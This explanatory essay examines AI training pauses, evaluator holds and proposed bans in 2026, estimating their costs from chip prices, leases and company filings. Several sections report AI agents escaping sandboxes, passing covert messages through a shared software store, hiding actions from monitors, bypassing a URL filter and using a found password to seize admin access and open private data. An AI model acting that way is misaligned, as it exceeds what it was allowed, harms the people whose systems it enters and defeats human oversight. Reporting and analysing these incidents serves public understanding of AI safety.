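# What it costs to enforce AI safety: training pauses, evaluator holds and government bans on training

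## Training runs and the ways to stop them

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability that any developer has reached. A few companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build such models through training runs, which are continuous computations on many thousands of specialised chips. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused or postponed some of their own training, outside evaluators gained access inside AI companies, the US government took a released model offline for 18 days, and members of Congress introduced bills to halt training above a set amount of computation. The cost of such a restraint depends largely on which stage of a model's life it interrupts and what the developer may still do in the meantime.

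### From first experiments to release

Work on a model begins with small experiments. Researchers design a change that might improve a model, write tests for it, build the software to try it at scale, and look for bugs and unsafe behaviour. Successful changes go into what OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calls a core training run. Companies that have stopped larger runs have mostly let small experiments continue, though OpenAI held some of those back too in late summer 2026.

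In pretraining, the model acquires its basic abilities by learning from a very large body of data. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes this as the most expensive and time-consuming stage. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on about 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days. Later runs could be far larger. Josh You, an analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips, and that OpenAI had around 500,000 in total at the start of 2025. OpenAI also needed those chips to answer customers' requests and run experiments. A big pretraining run therefore displaces other work, and stopping it frees chips for that work.

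A developer can pause at this stage by delaying the start of a training run. UA.News reports that Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 while smaller internal research continued. A developer can also halt a run midway, because engineers regularly save copies of the partly trained model and can resume from the latest one.

In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes next, the model attempts tasks, such as writing a working program, and the training software adjusts it according to a score. Many of these tasks let the model run code or use other tools, so developers confine it to a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that limits what it can reach. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) ranks large RL runs among the company's riskiest work, because they can combine a capable model with access to tools,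 sensitive systems and networks. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and delayed its largest planned run for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued. According to OpenAI, when it restricted work on Astra, a forthcoming model with strong hacking abilities, most of the RL computing power this freed in the following week went to other models.

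A company's staff often use a model before its public release, which is called internal deployment. This has become a large part of AI research. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) for every workday of human labour. Some of that effort goes into building later models. If models come to build more capable successors, which then do the same, the process is called recursive self-improvement. A stop at the internal deployment stage prevents researchers from using the new model, but they continue working with older ones. Formal safety procedures have covered internal use less fully than release. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models that the company deploys externally and only "in some cases internally".

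METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares developers' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. These policies provide for evaluations during training, before deployment and after it. Shortly before release, a model is repeatedly tested and repaired, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. After a bad result, the developer may make the model refuse certain requests or may postpone the release. But by then the model's weights exist. These are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run it. Hackers could therefore steal a finished model before its release, which Luisa Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives as a reason why some experts want restraints to apply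 earlier.

Releasing the model puts it into products and lets other companies use it in their software. If the release is stopped just beforehand, the developer has a finished model that earns nothing from customers, although its own staff may still be able to use it. Withdrawing the model after release also takes away a service that customers may already depend on. Older products can stay available in either case. As Rodriguez points out, companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and people could still use ChatGPT or Claude exactly as before.

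### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Researchers had proposed stops of this kind before any company urgently needed one. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, described a scheme in which developers would pause whenever a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities. An incident in July 2026 made pausing a practical question.

OpenAI was then testing how well several of its models could hack, with their safeguards reduced. The test included tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, and agents stuck on such tasks looked for answers elsewhere. They bypassed the controls separating them from the internet, used a shared software store to leave one another messages, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems. They also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026)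 states that no human directed these actions. METR investigated independently and found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly over six days and about 1,200 had exchanged messages, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

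Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI kept for internal use. A release check would not have covered that model, and the damage occurred during the kind of testing that comes before such a check, so the restraints that followed applied to training and internal work as much as to finished products. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and delayed its large RL runs. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

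Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development for two reasons, the incident and the growing use of AI to build AI, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

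### Who can stop a model, and how

The developer has the most direct control, because its staff start the runs and can end them. An outside evaluator can examine a model, but can stop it only if the developer has agreed to wait or is legally required to. No law required outside evaluation when NPR examined the field in the autumn of 2026, and the European Union's AI Act only recommends it. Rodriguez recounts that testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. A government does not need the developer's consent, but it does need legal authority and some way to learn what is happening inside the company. Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (August 2026) found no formal agreement to slow down anywhere in the industry, although the White House had a plan to vet frontier models before wide release.

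A pause is a stop that a developer imposes on its own training or its own use of a model. For example, OpenAI went two weeks without RL training on its latest models. OpenAI also described its largest planned RL run as "on hold", but this was a pause too, because the company chose the conditions for resuming and restarted the run itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) records that the run restarted on 28 August, after the company had put new safety and security requirements in place.

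A hold lasts until an evaluator or a government finishes a review. NPR reported that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days to examine Astra before its release. If OpenAI had also committed not to release the model until SecureBio finished, those days would have been a short hold.

A block is a government order against one model or training run. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei proposed mandatory testing of frontier models, backed by a government power to block or reverse a release. An order under that power would leave the developer's other models on sale.

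A ban is a legal prohibition on a class of training or of models, whoever builds them. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the nonprofit AI Futures Project, includes one as its simplest option. It would temporarily forbid US companies from improving the capabilities of their frontier models, including models they use only internally. The proposal calls this a "pause", but it is a temporary ban because companies would have no choice. The bills in Congress would instead use a threshold of computing power to define what is banned.

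A waiting period is a fixed time after training during which a developer may not use a new model to improve later ones. It ends on a set day regardless of test results. In November 2026, Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Its staff may still use the model for safety and security work during those days.

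A compute cap limits how much computing power a company may use for a given purpose. In an example from the AI Futures Project, companies must use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. That leaves at most 5% for research that raises capabilities. Such a rule slows the development of better models while letting companies keep all their chips running.

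### What a stop is for

Those who call for a stop want time to finish protective work before a model becomes more capable or more people gain access to it. Engineers can secure the weights against theft, evaluators can test how the model behaves, and researchers can fix the faults the tests expose, such as a scoring system that rewards cheating. OpenAI spent its two weeks strengthening its research systems, attacking them to find weaknesses, and extending its monitoring. An open letter from 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asks for tools that would give industry and government "the option to buy time" for this kind of work, but does not ask for an immediate slowdown. Altman told a podcast that society might also need time "to harden" around new capabilities, Axios reported. Amodei, who heads a company with much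 at stake, believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure if developers used it for alignment (the work of making AI systems behave as their makers intend), but nobody has measured the effect. The value of the time also depends on how good the tests are. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the settings in which evaluators ran the tests.

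### Four kinds of cost

Idle resources are the chips, buildings and staff that a developer keeps paying for while a stop keeps them from their intended work. The developer loses less than it spends on them because it can use the chips for other work, as OpenAI did when it restricted Astra. A broad stop leaves fewer alternatives. AI Futures Project notes that if companies could use their computing power only to serve customers, they would have to leave idle whatever the customers did not need. New safeguards also cost money, and that expense is easily confused with the cost of stopping. OpenAI wrote that meeting its higher security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not say how much came from the engineering and how much from the stopped runs.

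Later revenue is the income that a developer receives late, or never receives, because a model reaches customers late. Existing products keep selling during a delay, and much of the new model's income may only arrive later. The developer permanently loses what customers spend elsewhere in the meantime and what the model can no longer earn because competitors have caught up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentary otherwise sceptical of Anthropic's pauses, reports that the company told investors before its stock-market listing that safety measures could slow its gains in capability relative to competitors and cost it revenue.

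A developer that pauses training loses technical ground to rivals that keep going. Rodriguez estimates that a company that paused for a month today would let its competitors get about a month ahead, and argues that the gap would grow faster if a competitor's AI could do all the research by itself. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused alone, the others would carry on, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. How much ground a developer loses depends on who else has to stop. A rule that binds every US company leaves their positions relative to one another much the same, but it does not bind developers abroad.

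The public also loses out when the benefits of better models, such as those in medicine, arrive later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have risky surgery, who may die from the operation but may also die from the disease while waiting. Some of the delayed benefits would be protective, since OpenAI expects more capable models to help secure critical infrastructure and do safety research. Rodriguez replies that people are nowhere near making the most of the models they already have, and that a stop on new training would leave those in use. The disagreement is about how much of the benefit requires models that do not yet exist.

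Adding these losses together would count some of them twice. When a customer leaves a paused company for a rival, the company loses both revenue and competitive position, but the rival gains a sale and the customer still has a model to use. The company therefore loses much more than society does. Society can lose more than the company when a delayed model has no close substitute, because the developer would have captured only part of the model's value to its users.

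## What a stopped training cluster costs

No AI company appears to have published the full cost of one of its pauses. Outsiders can estimate its main parts from chip prices, lease terms and the accounts that Anthropic filed in October 2026, shortly before it listed its shares. Most of the cost of a training cluster, a large group of linked chips, is fixed, because the company has either already bought the chips or owes rent on them whether or not they are running.

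### The formula

One formula combines the cost of idle resources with the income lost to a late release:

Direct cost = D × (F × u − S) + R × M

D is the number of days training stops. F is the cluster's fixed daily cost, u is the share of its capacity that the stop leaves unused, and S is the amount the developer saves each day, mostly on electricity. R is the number of days the release is delayed. M is the margin lost on each day of delay, which is the lost revenue minus the cost of earning it.

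u includes only capacity that the stop leaves unused. Even without a stop, every cluster has some idle chips, such as spares, broken machines and racks not yet switched on. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies report how they use their computing power, and its invented example of such a report puts 7% of capacity in this idle category. A chip moved to less valuable work counts as partly unused. If the new work is worth half of what the chip costs, half of the chip counts toward u.

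R is often smaller than D. While training is stopped, staff can do work they would otherwise have done later, such as preparing data, writing tests and repairing faults. Developers are also adding chips quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites forecasts implying that the computing power of OpenAI and Anthropic will grow roughly fourfold during 2026. At that rate, a developer's computing power grows about 17% in six weeks. A run that would have taken 100 days takes 85 on a cluster 17% larger, so starting it 42 days late delays the finish by only about 27 days. This assumes that the run gets the same share of the larger total and speeds up in proportion, which is optimistic for very large runs. The developer could instead use the extra capacity to train a bigger model, in which case customers wait the full 42 days but get a better model.

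### Owned chips and rented chips

Suppose a developer paid $35,000 each for 100,000 accelerators (specialised AI chips), or $3.5 billion in total. If the developer writes them off evenly over four years, the chips lose about $2.4 million in value every day, or about $100 million over six weeks.

The $35,000 is an assumption, but we can check it against rental prices. The write-off comes to $1.00 per hour of each chip's life. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that an Nvidia H800 chip rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, which also has to cover buildings, electricity and the owner's profit. At those rents, 100,000 chips would cost $150 million to $300 million over six weeks.

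Switching the chips off saves little. Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, has just over 300 megawatts of capacity for about 220,000 Nvidia chips, or about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would draw about 136 megawatts. At an assumed price of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, switching it off would save around $230,000 a day, a tenth of the write-off. With every chip off for six weeks, the owner would still lose about $91 million.

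Anthropic rents Colossus 1 and part of a second SpaceX site, Colossus II. SpaceX disclosed the price in May 2026, in the prospectus for its public share sale. Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to the passage reproduced in Willison (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the same figure. That is about $41 million a day, so six weeks with every chip idle would cost $1.7 billion. For comparison, Anthropic's first quarterly operating profit, for April to June 2026, was close to $1 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

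The companies have since enlarged the deal. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter article that compares the two companies' filings, puts the new rent at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. Anthropic expected full delivery in December 2026. Payments were still well below that level in the third quarter, when SpaceX earned about $1.68 billion a month from an unnamed customer that Bloomberg reported was Anthropic.

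| | Owned chips | SpaceX lease, June 2026 terms | SpaceX lease at full delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 100,000 | about 325,000 | – |
| Fixed cost per day | $2.4 million | $41 million | $102 million |
| Fixed cost per chip-hour | $1.00 | about $5.30 | – |
| Six weeks with every chip idle | $100 million | $1.7 billion | $4.3 billion |

On the June terms, the lease costs about 17 times as much per day as the owned cluster, because it covers 3.25 times as many chips and each chip costs more than five times as much per hour. Some of the rented chips are newer and more powerful than others. The rent also covers much more than the chips' loss of value, though the buildings probably account for little of the rest. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that SpaceX built its first two Colossus II clusters for $2.7 million per megawatt, roughly a quarter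 of the industry benchmark. That figure almost certainly excludes the chips, since the roughly 700 chips that a megawatt can power would cost about $25 million at $35,000 each.

Scarcity explains part of the price. Epoch AI reports that rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and it thinks Anthropic may be paying SpaceX a large premium. When chips are scarce, the write-off understates what an owner loses by leaving them idle, because the owner could have rented them out.

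Anthropic could not reduce the cost of a short pause by cancelling the lease. Either side may leave on 90 days' notice, but cannot give notice until the initial periods under the two agreements end, in January and March 2027. Even after that, a six-week pause would end before the notice period did.

### How much of a company's computing a stop affects

A company rarely uses most of its chips for the final training run, which produces the model it releases. Denain and Wu separate this run from the rest of a developer's research, which includes experiments at various sizes, generating artificial training data, and training models that are never released. They estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that final runs accounted for 9.6% of it. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers.

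Three companies are a small sample, and the MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model whose training cost is uncertain. Without that model's training cost, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%. The shares also measure spending rather than computation. Still, the three companies differ greatly in size and business, and each spent most of its research money on something other than final training runs.

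AI companies must divide their chips between research and serving customers. OpenAI split its computing about evenly between the two in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic used a larger share for research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that at most 27% of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went on serving paying customers. At least 66% went on training, research and its own use of Claude, and up to 7% went on free public access.

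These shares allow a rough estimate of how the cost of a stop depends on which chips sit idle. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports from a later version of the filing that Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or about $107 million a day. If the research share was still 66%, leaving all research chips idle for six weeks would waste about $3 billion. If final runs took a tenth of research spending, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, leaving only the chips used for those runs idle for six weeks would waste about $300 million.

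The second figure is an annual average, but final runs are not spread evenly over the year. A developer may have no large run under way for months and then commit a big block of chips to one. A pause during such a run affects far more than a tenth of research capacity, while a pause between runs may affect almost none.

### The price of a frontier run

Estimates of what a run costs are better for 2024 than for later years. Epoch AI puts the cost of the final runs for all the models OpenAI published or released in the year to March 2025, including GPT-4.5, at about $500 million in total, excluding earlier trial runs. Epoch AI also reported a projection that OpenAI's research computing would grow to about $9 billion in 2025. If final runs took a tenth of that, as in 2024, they cost about $900 million. For 2026, OpenAI committed about $50 billion to computing of all kinds. If half of that goes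 to research and a tenth of the research share goes to final runs, those runs would cost about $2.5 billion. Both estimates assume that the 2024 share still holds, which nobody outside the company can check.

Another way is to start from the size of the run. Denain and Wu use this equation:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The estimate for pretraining on the H800 assumes a top speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second and utilisation, the fraction of that speed the chip reaches in practice, of 15% to 35%. A run of 10^27 FLOP would then take between 0.8 and 1.9 billion chip-hours and cost between $1.2 billion and $5.6 billion, at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. A leading US developer would probably pay towards the lower end of that range, because the H800 has slower memory and connections than the chips sold in the United States.

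Pausing a training run costs a developer only the two items in the formula, the capacity left unused during the pause and the income lost by releasing later. The price of the run itself is not an added cost, because the developer keeps the saved copy of the model and spends the rest of the budget when the run resumes.

### Other work for the chips

The chips are unlikely to sit fully idle because most of them can do other work. When Anthropic signed the SpaceX lease, Tom Brown, the company's chief compute officer, announced that it would also use newer chips at Colossus II. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that the capacity would go primarily to answering Claude subscribers' requests, which could continue during a stop on training. The $1.7 billion in the table is therefore an upper limit, and an ordinary training pause would cost far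 less.

Anthropic could also use its training chips to serve customers. It manages its computing power as a single pool and told investors that customers wanted more than it could supply. In the first half of 2026 it earned $16.29 billion in revenue and spent $2.38 billion on computing for paying customers, or almost $7 of revenue for every dollar of computing. Additional chips would earn less than this average, since the most valuable requests presumably get served already, but even a fifth of it would more than cover the cost of the chips. For a company that is turning customers away, a pause in training could bring in money in the short run, and the real loss would come from the delay to the next model.

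The freed chips could save money too. In the third quarter Anthropic used $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which it said cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. A developer in that position could move its training chips to customers' work and let some of the short-term contracts lapse. The saving would depend on when each contract came up for renewal.

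Some of a stopped cluster's capacity can go to safety work, such as evaluators' tests and software that monitors what other models are doing. Smaller experiments can use much more of it, because they are already a large part of research. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast that such experiments are essential before a long pretraining run, Transformer reported. A team that uses a six-week delay to do them may end up with a better run.

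That saving has a drawback if the pause is meant to slow the growth of AI capabilities. Much of the improvement in models comes from experiments with training methods. If the developer moves all its chips to such experiments, u falls to nearly zero, but the pause slows progress less. If the pause is meant only to keep a particular model away from tools and networks until the company has better security, experiments with weaker models do not defeat that purpose.

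Suppose the owner of 100,000 chips finds full-value work for 80% of them and switches off the rest. The formula gives a six-week cost of about $18 million, after savings on electricity, compared with $91 million if all the chips were off.

Developers would find it harder to rent out their idle chips if many of them stopped at once, because they would all be offering chips to the same customers, and rents would fall. Other customers would remain, since Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. But a customer outside the frontier companies may not want hundreds of thousands of chips for a few weeks, particularly if nobody can say when the pause will end.

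### Income from a late model

For a developer with large sales, a late release can cost more than idle chips. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or $184 million a day. Tom's Hardware calculated that in the first half of the year the company kept about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, partners' fees and marketing. If a new model would have raised revenue by 10% from its first day on sale, each day of delay would cost about $12 million in margin. Delaying the release by the full 42 days of a stop would cost about $510 million, and a 27-day delay would cost about $330 million.

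The 10% is only illustrative. How much a new model adds depends on how much better it is than the old one, what competitors sell in the meantime, and whether the developer has enough chips to meet demand. While a developer cannot serve all the demand it already has, a better model brings in more money only if customers pay a higher price for it or if it needs less computing per task. Some new models do need less. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, partly through greater efficiency. Delaying such a model means running a less efficient one for longer.

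### Costs outside the formula

To restart training, engineers have to load the last saved copy of the model, repeat any computation done after it was saved, and check that thousands of machines work together again. Each day of this work costs the owner of 100,000 chips another $2.4 million. If the developer lent the chips to customers during the pause, it must also take them back and either turn those customers away or rent capacity elsewhere at short-term prices.

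A pause costs more when the chips are new. An even write-off assigns the same value to every day of a chip's life, but Epoch AI notes that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so an hour on a given chip is worth less as better ones arrive. If the $3.5 billion is spread over four years in line with that decline, the cluster loses about $3.9 million a day when new and $1.4 million a day at the end. Six idle weeks at the start would then cost about $160 million, compared with $100 million under an even write-off. The rise in rents during 2026 was an exception to this decline, because the shortage kept older chips valuable.

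Staff are a smaller expense. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work during its delay of at least six weeks. Even at an assumed $1 million a year each, 100 people cost less than $12 million over six weeks, and their pay is not wasted if the safety work is useful. The company does give up the progress they would have made on the next model, which is much harder to price.

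Payments to suppliers continue while a cluster is stopped. Anthropic must pay Google at least $114.5 billion by July 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. About 80% of the roughly $518 billion it had planned to spend over a decade was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that the company's customers can leave at any time, and that slower demand would put great pressure on its margins.

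Anthropic expected to pay $69.8 billion of its commitments in the twelve months after September 2026, or about $191 million a day, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Only $4.3 billion of that fell under arrangements with unmet conditions or with termination rights that a party could already use. A developer can keep making such payments through a six-week pause if its existing models keep selling. If the pause lasted a year or more, the developer would also have to find other uses for new chips that it had ordered for training and that arrived during the pause.

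Interest on debt is another fixed payment. If the owner of the 100,000 chips had borrowed the whole purchase price at an assumed 8%, it would owe about $770,000 a day in interest on top of the write-off. Some of Anthropic's suppliers also rely on outside lenders to buy chips and build data centres. Anthropic warned investors that if this financing became unavailable or more expensive, suppliers might deliver capacity late, charge more for it or fail to deliver it.

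## Pauses that AI companies impose on themselves

Most of the stops in 2026 were pauses, meaning that the developer both started and ended them. OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced models and once withdrew a planned release. Anthropic kept a finished model from the public for about four months, suspended some of its riskier RL training over the summer, and postponed the pretraining of its next model. Neither company has published the full cost of any of these decisions, but both have given dates and reasons that allow a rough estimate of the limits on that cost.

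### OpenAI's August pause

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, attributes OpenAI's August pause to an unreleased model that escaped its sandbox. This fits Altman's remark that the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to stop. Rodriguez attributes the pause to OpenAI's discovery that Astra was extremely good at hacking. Both reasons can be true, since a model this good at hacking is especially risky to train in a sandbox that other models have already escaped.

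On 18 August, OpenAI announced the two-week stop in RL training. It started its largest run on 28 August, after a delay that Rodriguez estimates at a few weeks. Smaller runs and customer products continued while the company shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI itself wrote the security requirements for the restart and decided when it had met them.

Rodriguez calls the decision expensive but does not give a sum. Idle chips would have wasted an estimated $960 million at most. This assumes that OpenAI spends half of its $50 billion computing commitment for 2026 on research, or about $68 million a day, and that all its research chips sat idle for two weeks. The actual waste was probably a small fraction of that sum, because OpenAI gave other models most of the RL computing it freed by restricting Astra.

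### Eleven days in September

By 11 September, Altman had raised with his staff the idea of a voluntary safety pause coordinated with rival companies, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Nine days later, OpenAI had to pause training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models without its rivals, after one of its research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. The Press Trust of India reported that month that the agent had bypassed a filter on web addresses and queried an outside chatbot.

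This pause disrupted more of the company's work than the August one, because staff also lost the use of the models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a company statement that RL training and "internal inference" (running trained models for the company's own purposes) resumed on 1 October. By then, AI agents were doing much of OpenAI's research work. Researchers could presumably still use older models, but those would have been less useful.

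OpenAI used the pause to test its own defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, or sandboxes. Some agents exploited unknown software flaws and badly configured services to get out, cross from one system to another and connect to the internet. Agents in separate sandboxes also exchanged messages. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, and could have let attackers run their own code on affected systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and restarted training. It disclosed the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened.

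Outside checks on the repairs were incomplete. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

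Leaving all of OpenAI's research chips idle for 11 days, at $68 million a day, would waste about $750 million. The pause covered only the most capable models, so the actual waste was probably much lower. The pause may also have eased a shortage of capacity for customers, if engineers could move some of the training chips to handle their requests. Siddiqui reported that heavy use of Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, so that existing subscribers would have enough capacity.

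### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, with training still stopped, OpenAI halted the rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. The existing GPT-6 Astra remained available.

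OpenAI may have dropped version 6.1 for a successor without ever ending the pause. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expected OpenAI's next challenge to Anthropic to come from version 6.2.

A shelved release has a different cost from a training pause. OpenAI had already paid to train GPT-6.1 and could keep using its chips, so the cost was lost sales. Those losses may have been modest at first, since OpenAI was already short of chips to serve its customers.

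OpenAI also lost some competitive position. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 six days earlier, and one blogger, thezvi, judged it clearly the best model available until OpenAI's next version appeared. GPT-6.1 would have been on sale during those weeks.

### Anthropic keeps Mythos from the public

Anthropic's longest pause of the year came before any of OpenAI's. In April 2026 the company said its new model, Mythos, was too dangerous for the public. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Customers could still use the company's Opus models during those months.

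Limiting access did not fully protect the model. Tech Trenches also reports that an unauthorised group reached Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

Amodei did not put a price on the lost lead, but Anthropic's accounts can be used to illustrate its possible cost. The company took in about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, with a margin of about 66%. If Mythos would have raised revenue by 10%, a 120-day delay cost about $710 million in margin. The 10% is a guess, and a chip shortage could have kept the gain smaller. The calculation also leaves out customers who chose a rival in the spring and stayed with it, which would raise the cost.

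Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims more broadly that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He has an obvious interest in saying so. To test the claim for Mythos, an outsider would need to know when competitors had equally good models and whether Anthropic had enough chips to sell Mythos widely in February.

### Anthropic's summer pause

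On 30 July, Anthropic announced that its staff had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. The prospectus it filed in October gave more detail on such failures. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* recounts that four models had escaped their testing environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours. An error in tests run with an outside partner had left the environment connected to the internet. One model kept working on an impossible task, found a stored password, and used it to gain administrator access to someone else's system. It then obtained more passwords, changed settings and opened a person's private data.

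Anthropic responded by suspending some cybersecurity evaluations and pausing its higher-risk RL environments, while other training continued. An RL environment is a set of tasks that a model trains on, with tools and a scoring method. The company's 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, described the RL pause as several weeks long.

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, and product teams stopped developing new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that pretraining researchers took on security work and that each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job. Anthropic itself judged whether teams had met the criteria.

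The pause accounts for only part of this cost. According to Fortune (2026), the 150 engineers began moving in April, more than three months before Anthropic announced the hacks. At an assumed $1 million a year each, their pay from April to August would come to about $60 million, and Anthropic got security work in return. Anthropic also blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, which may slow research for longer than the pause did. The unbuilt product features are a further loss, but there is no public estimate of its size.

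Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune that the summer's slowdowns were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of decisions that each company makes as problems arise. He also thought companies were still not using the extra time to build serious preventive controls.

### The postponed pretraining run

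Anthropic's next pause delayed the planned start of a new model's pretraining from November to January. Amodei announced the delay, of at least six weeks, on 30 November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he attributes it to a decision to require better alignment and security for the next generation of models than Anthropic had at the time. He adds that the delay was not caused by a safety incident or a credible concern about one.

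Current Claude models stayed on sale and smaller research projects continued. UA.News reports that Amodei said this research will make up for some of the delay but far from all of it. Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated clusters, has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, and is gradually replacing outside suppliers' software with its own.

The staff changes will probably outlast the delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of people, mainly from its RL, pretraining and inference teams, to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. These people won't be helping to develop Anthropic's next models while the transfers last.

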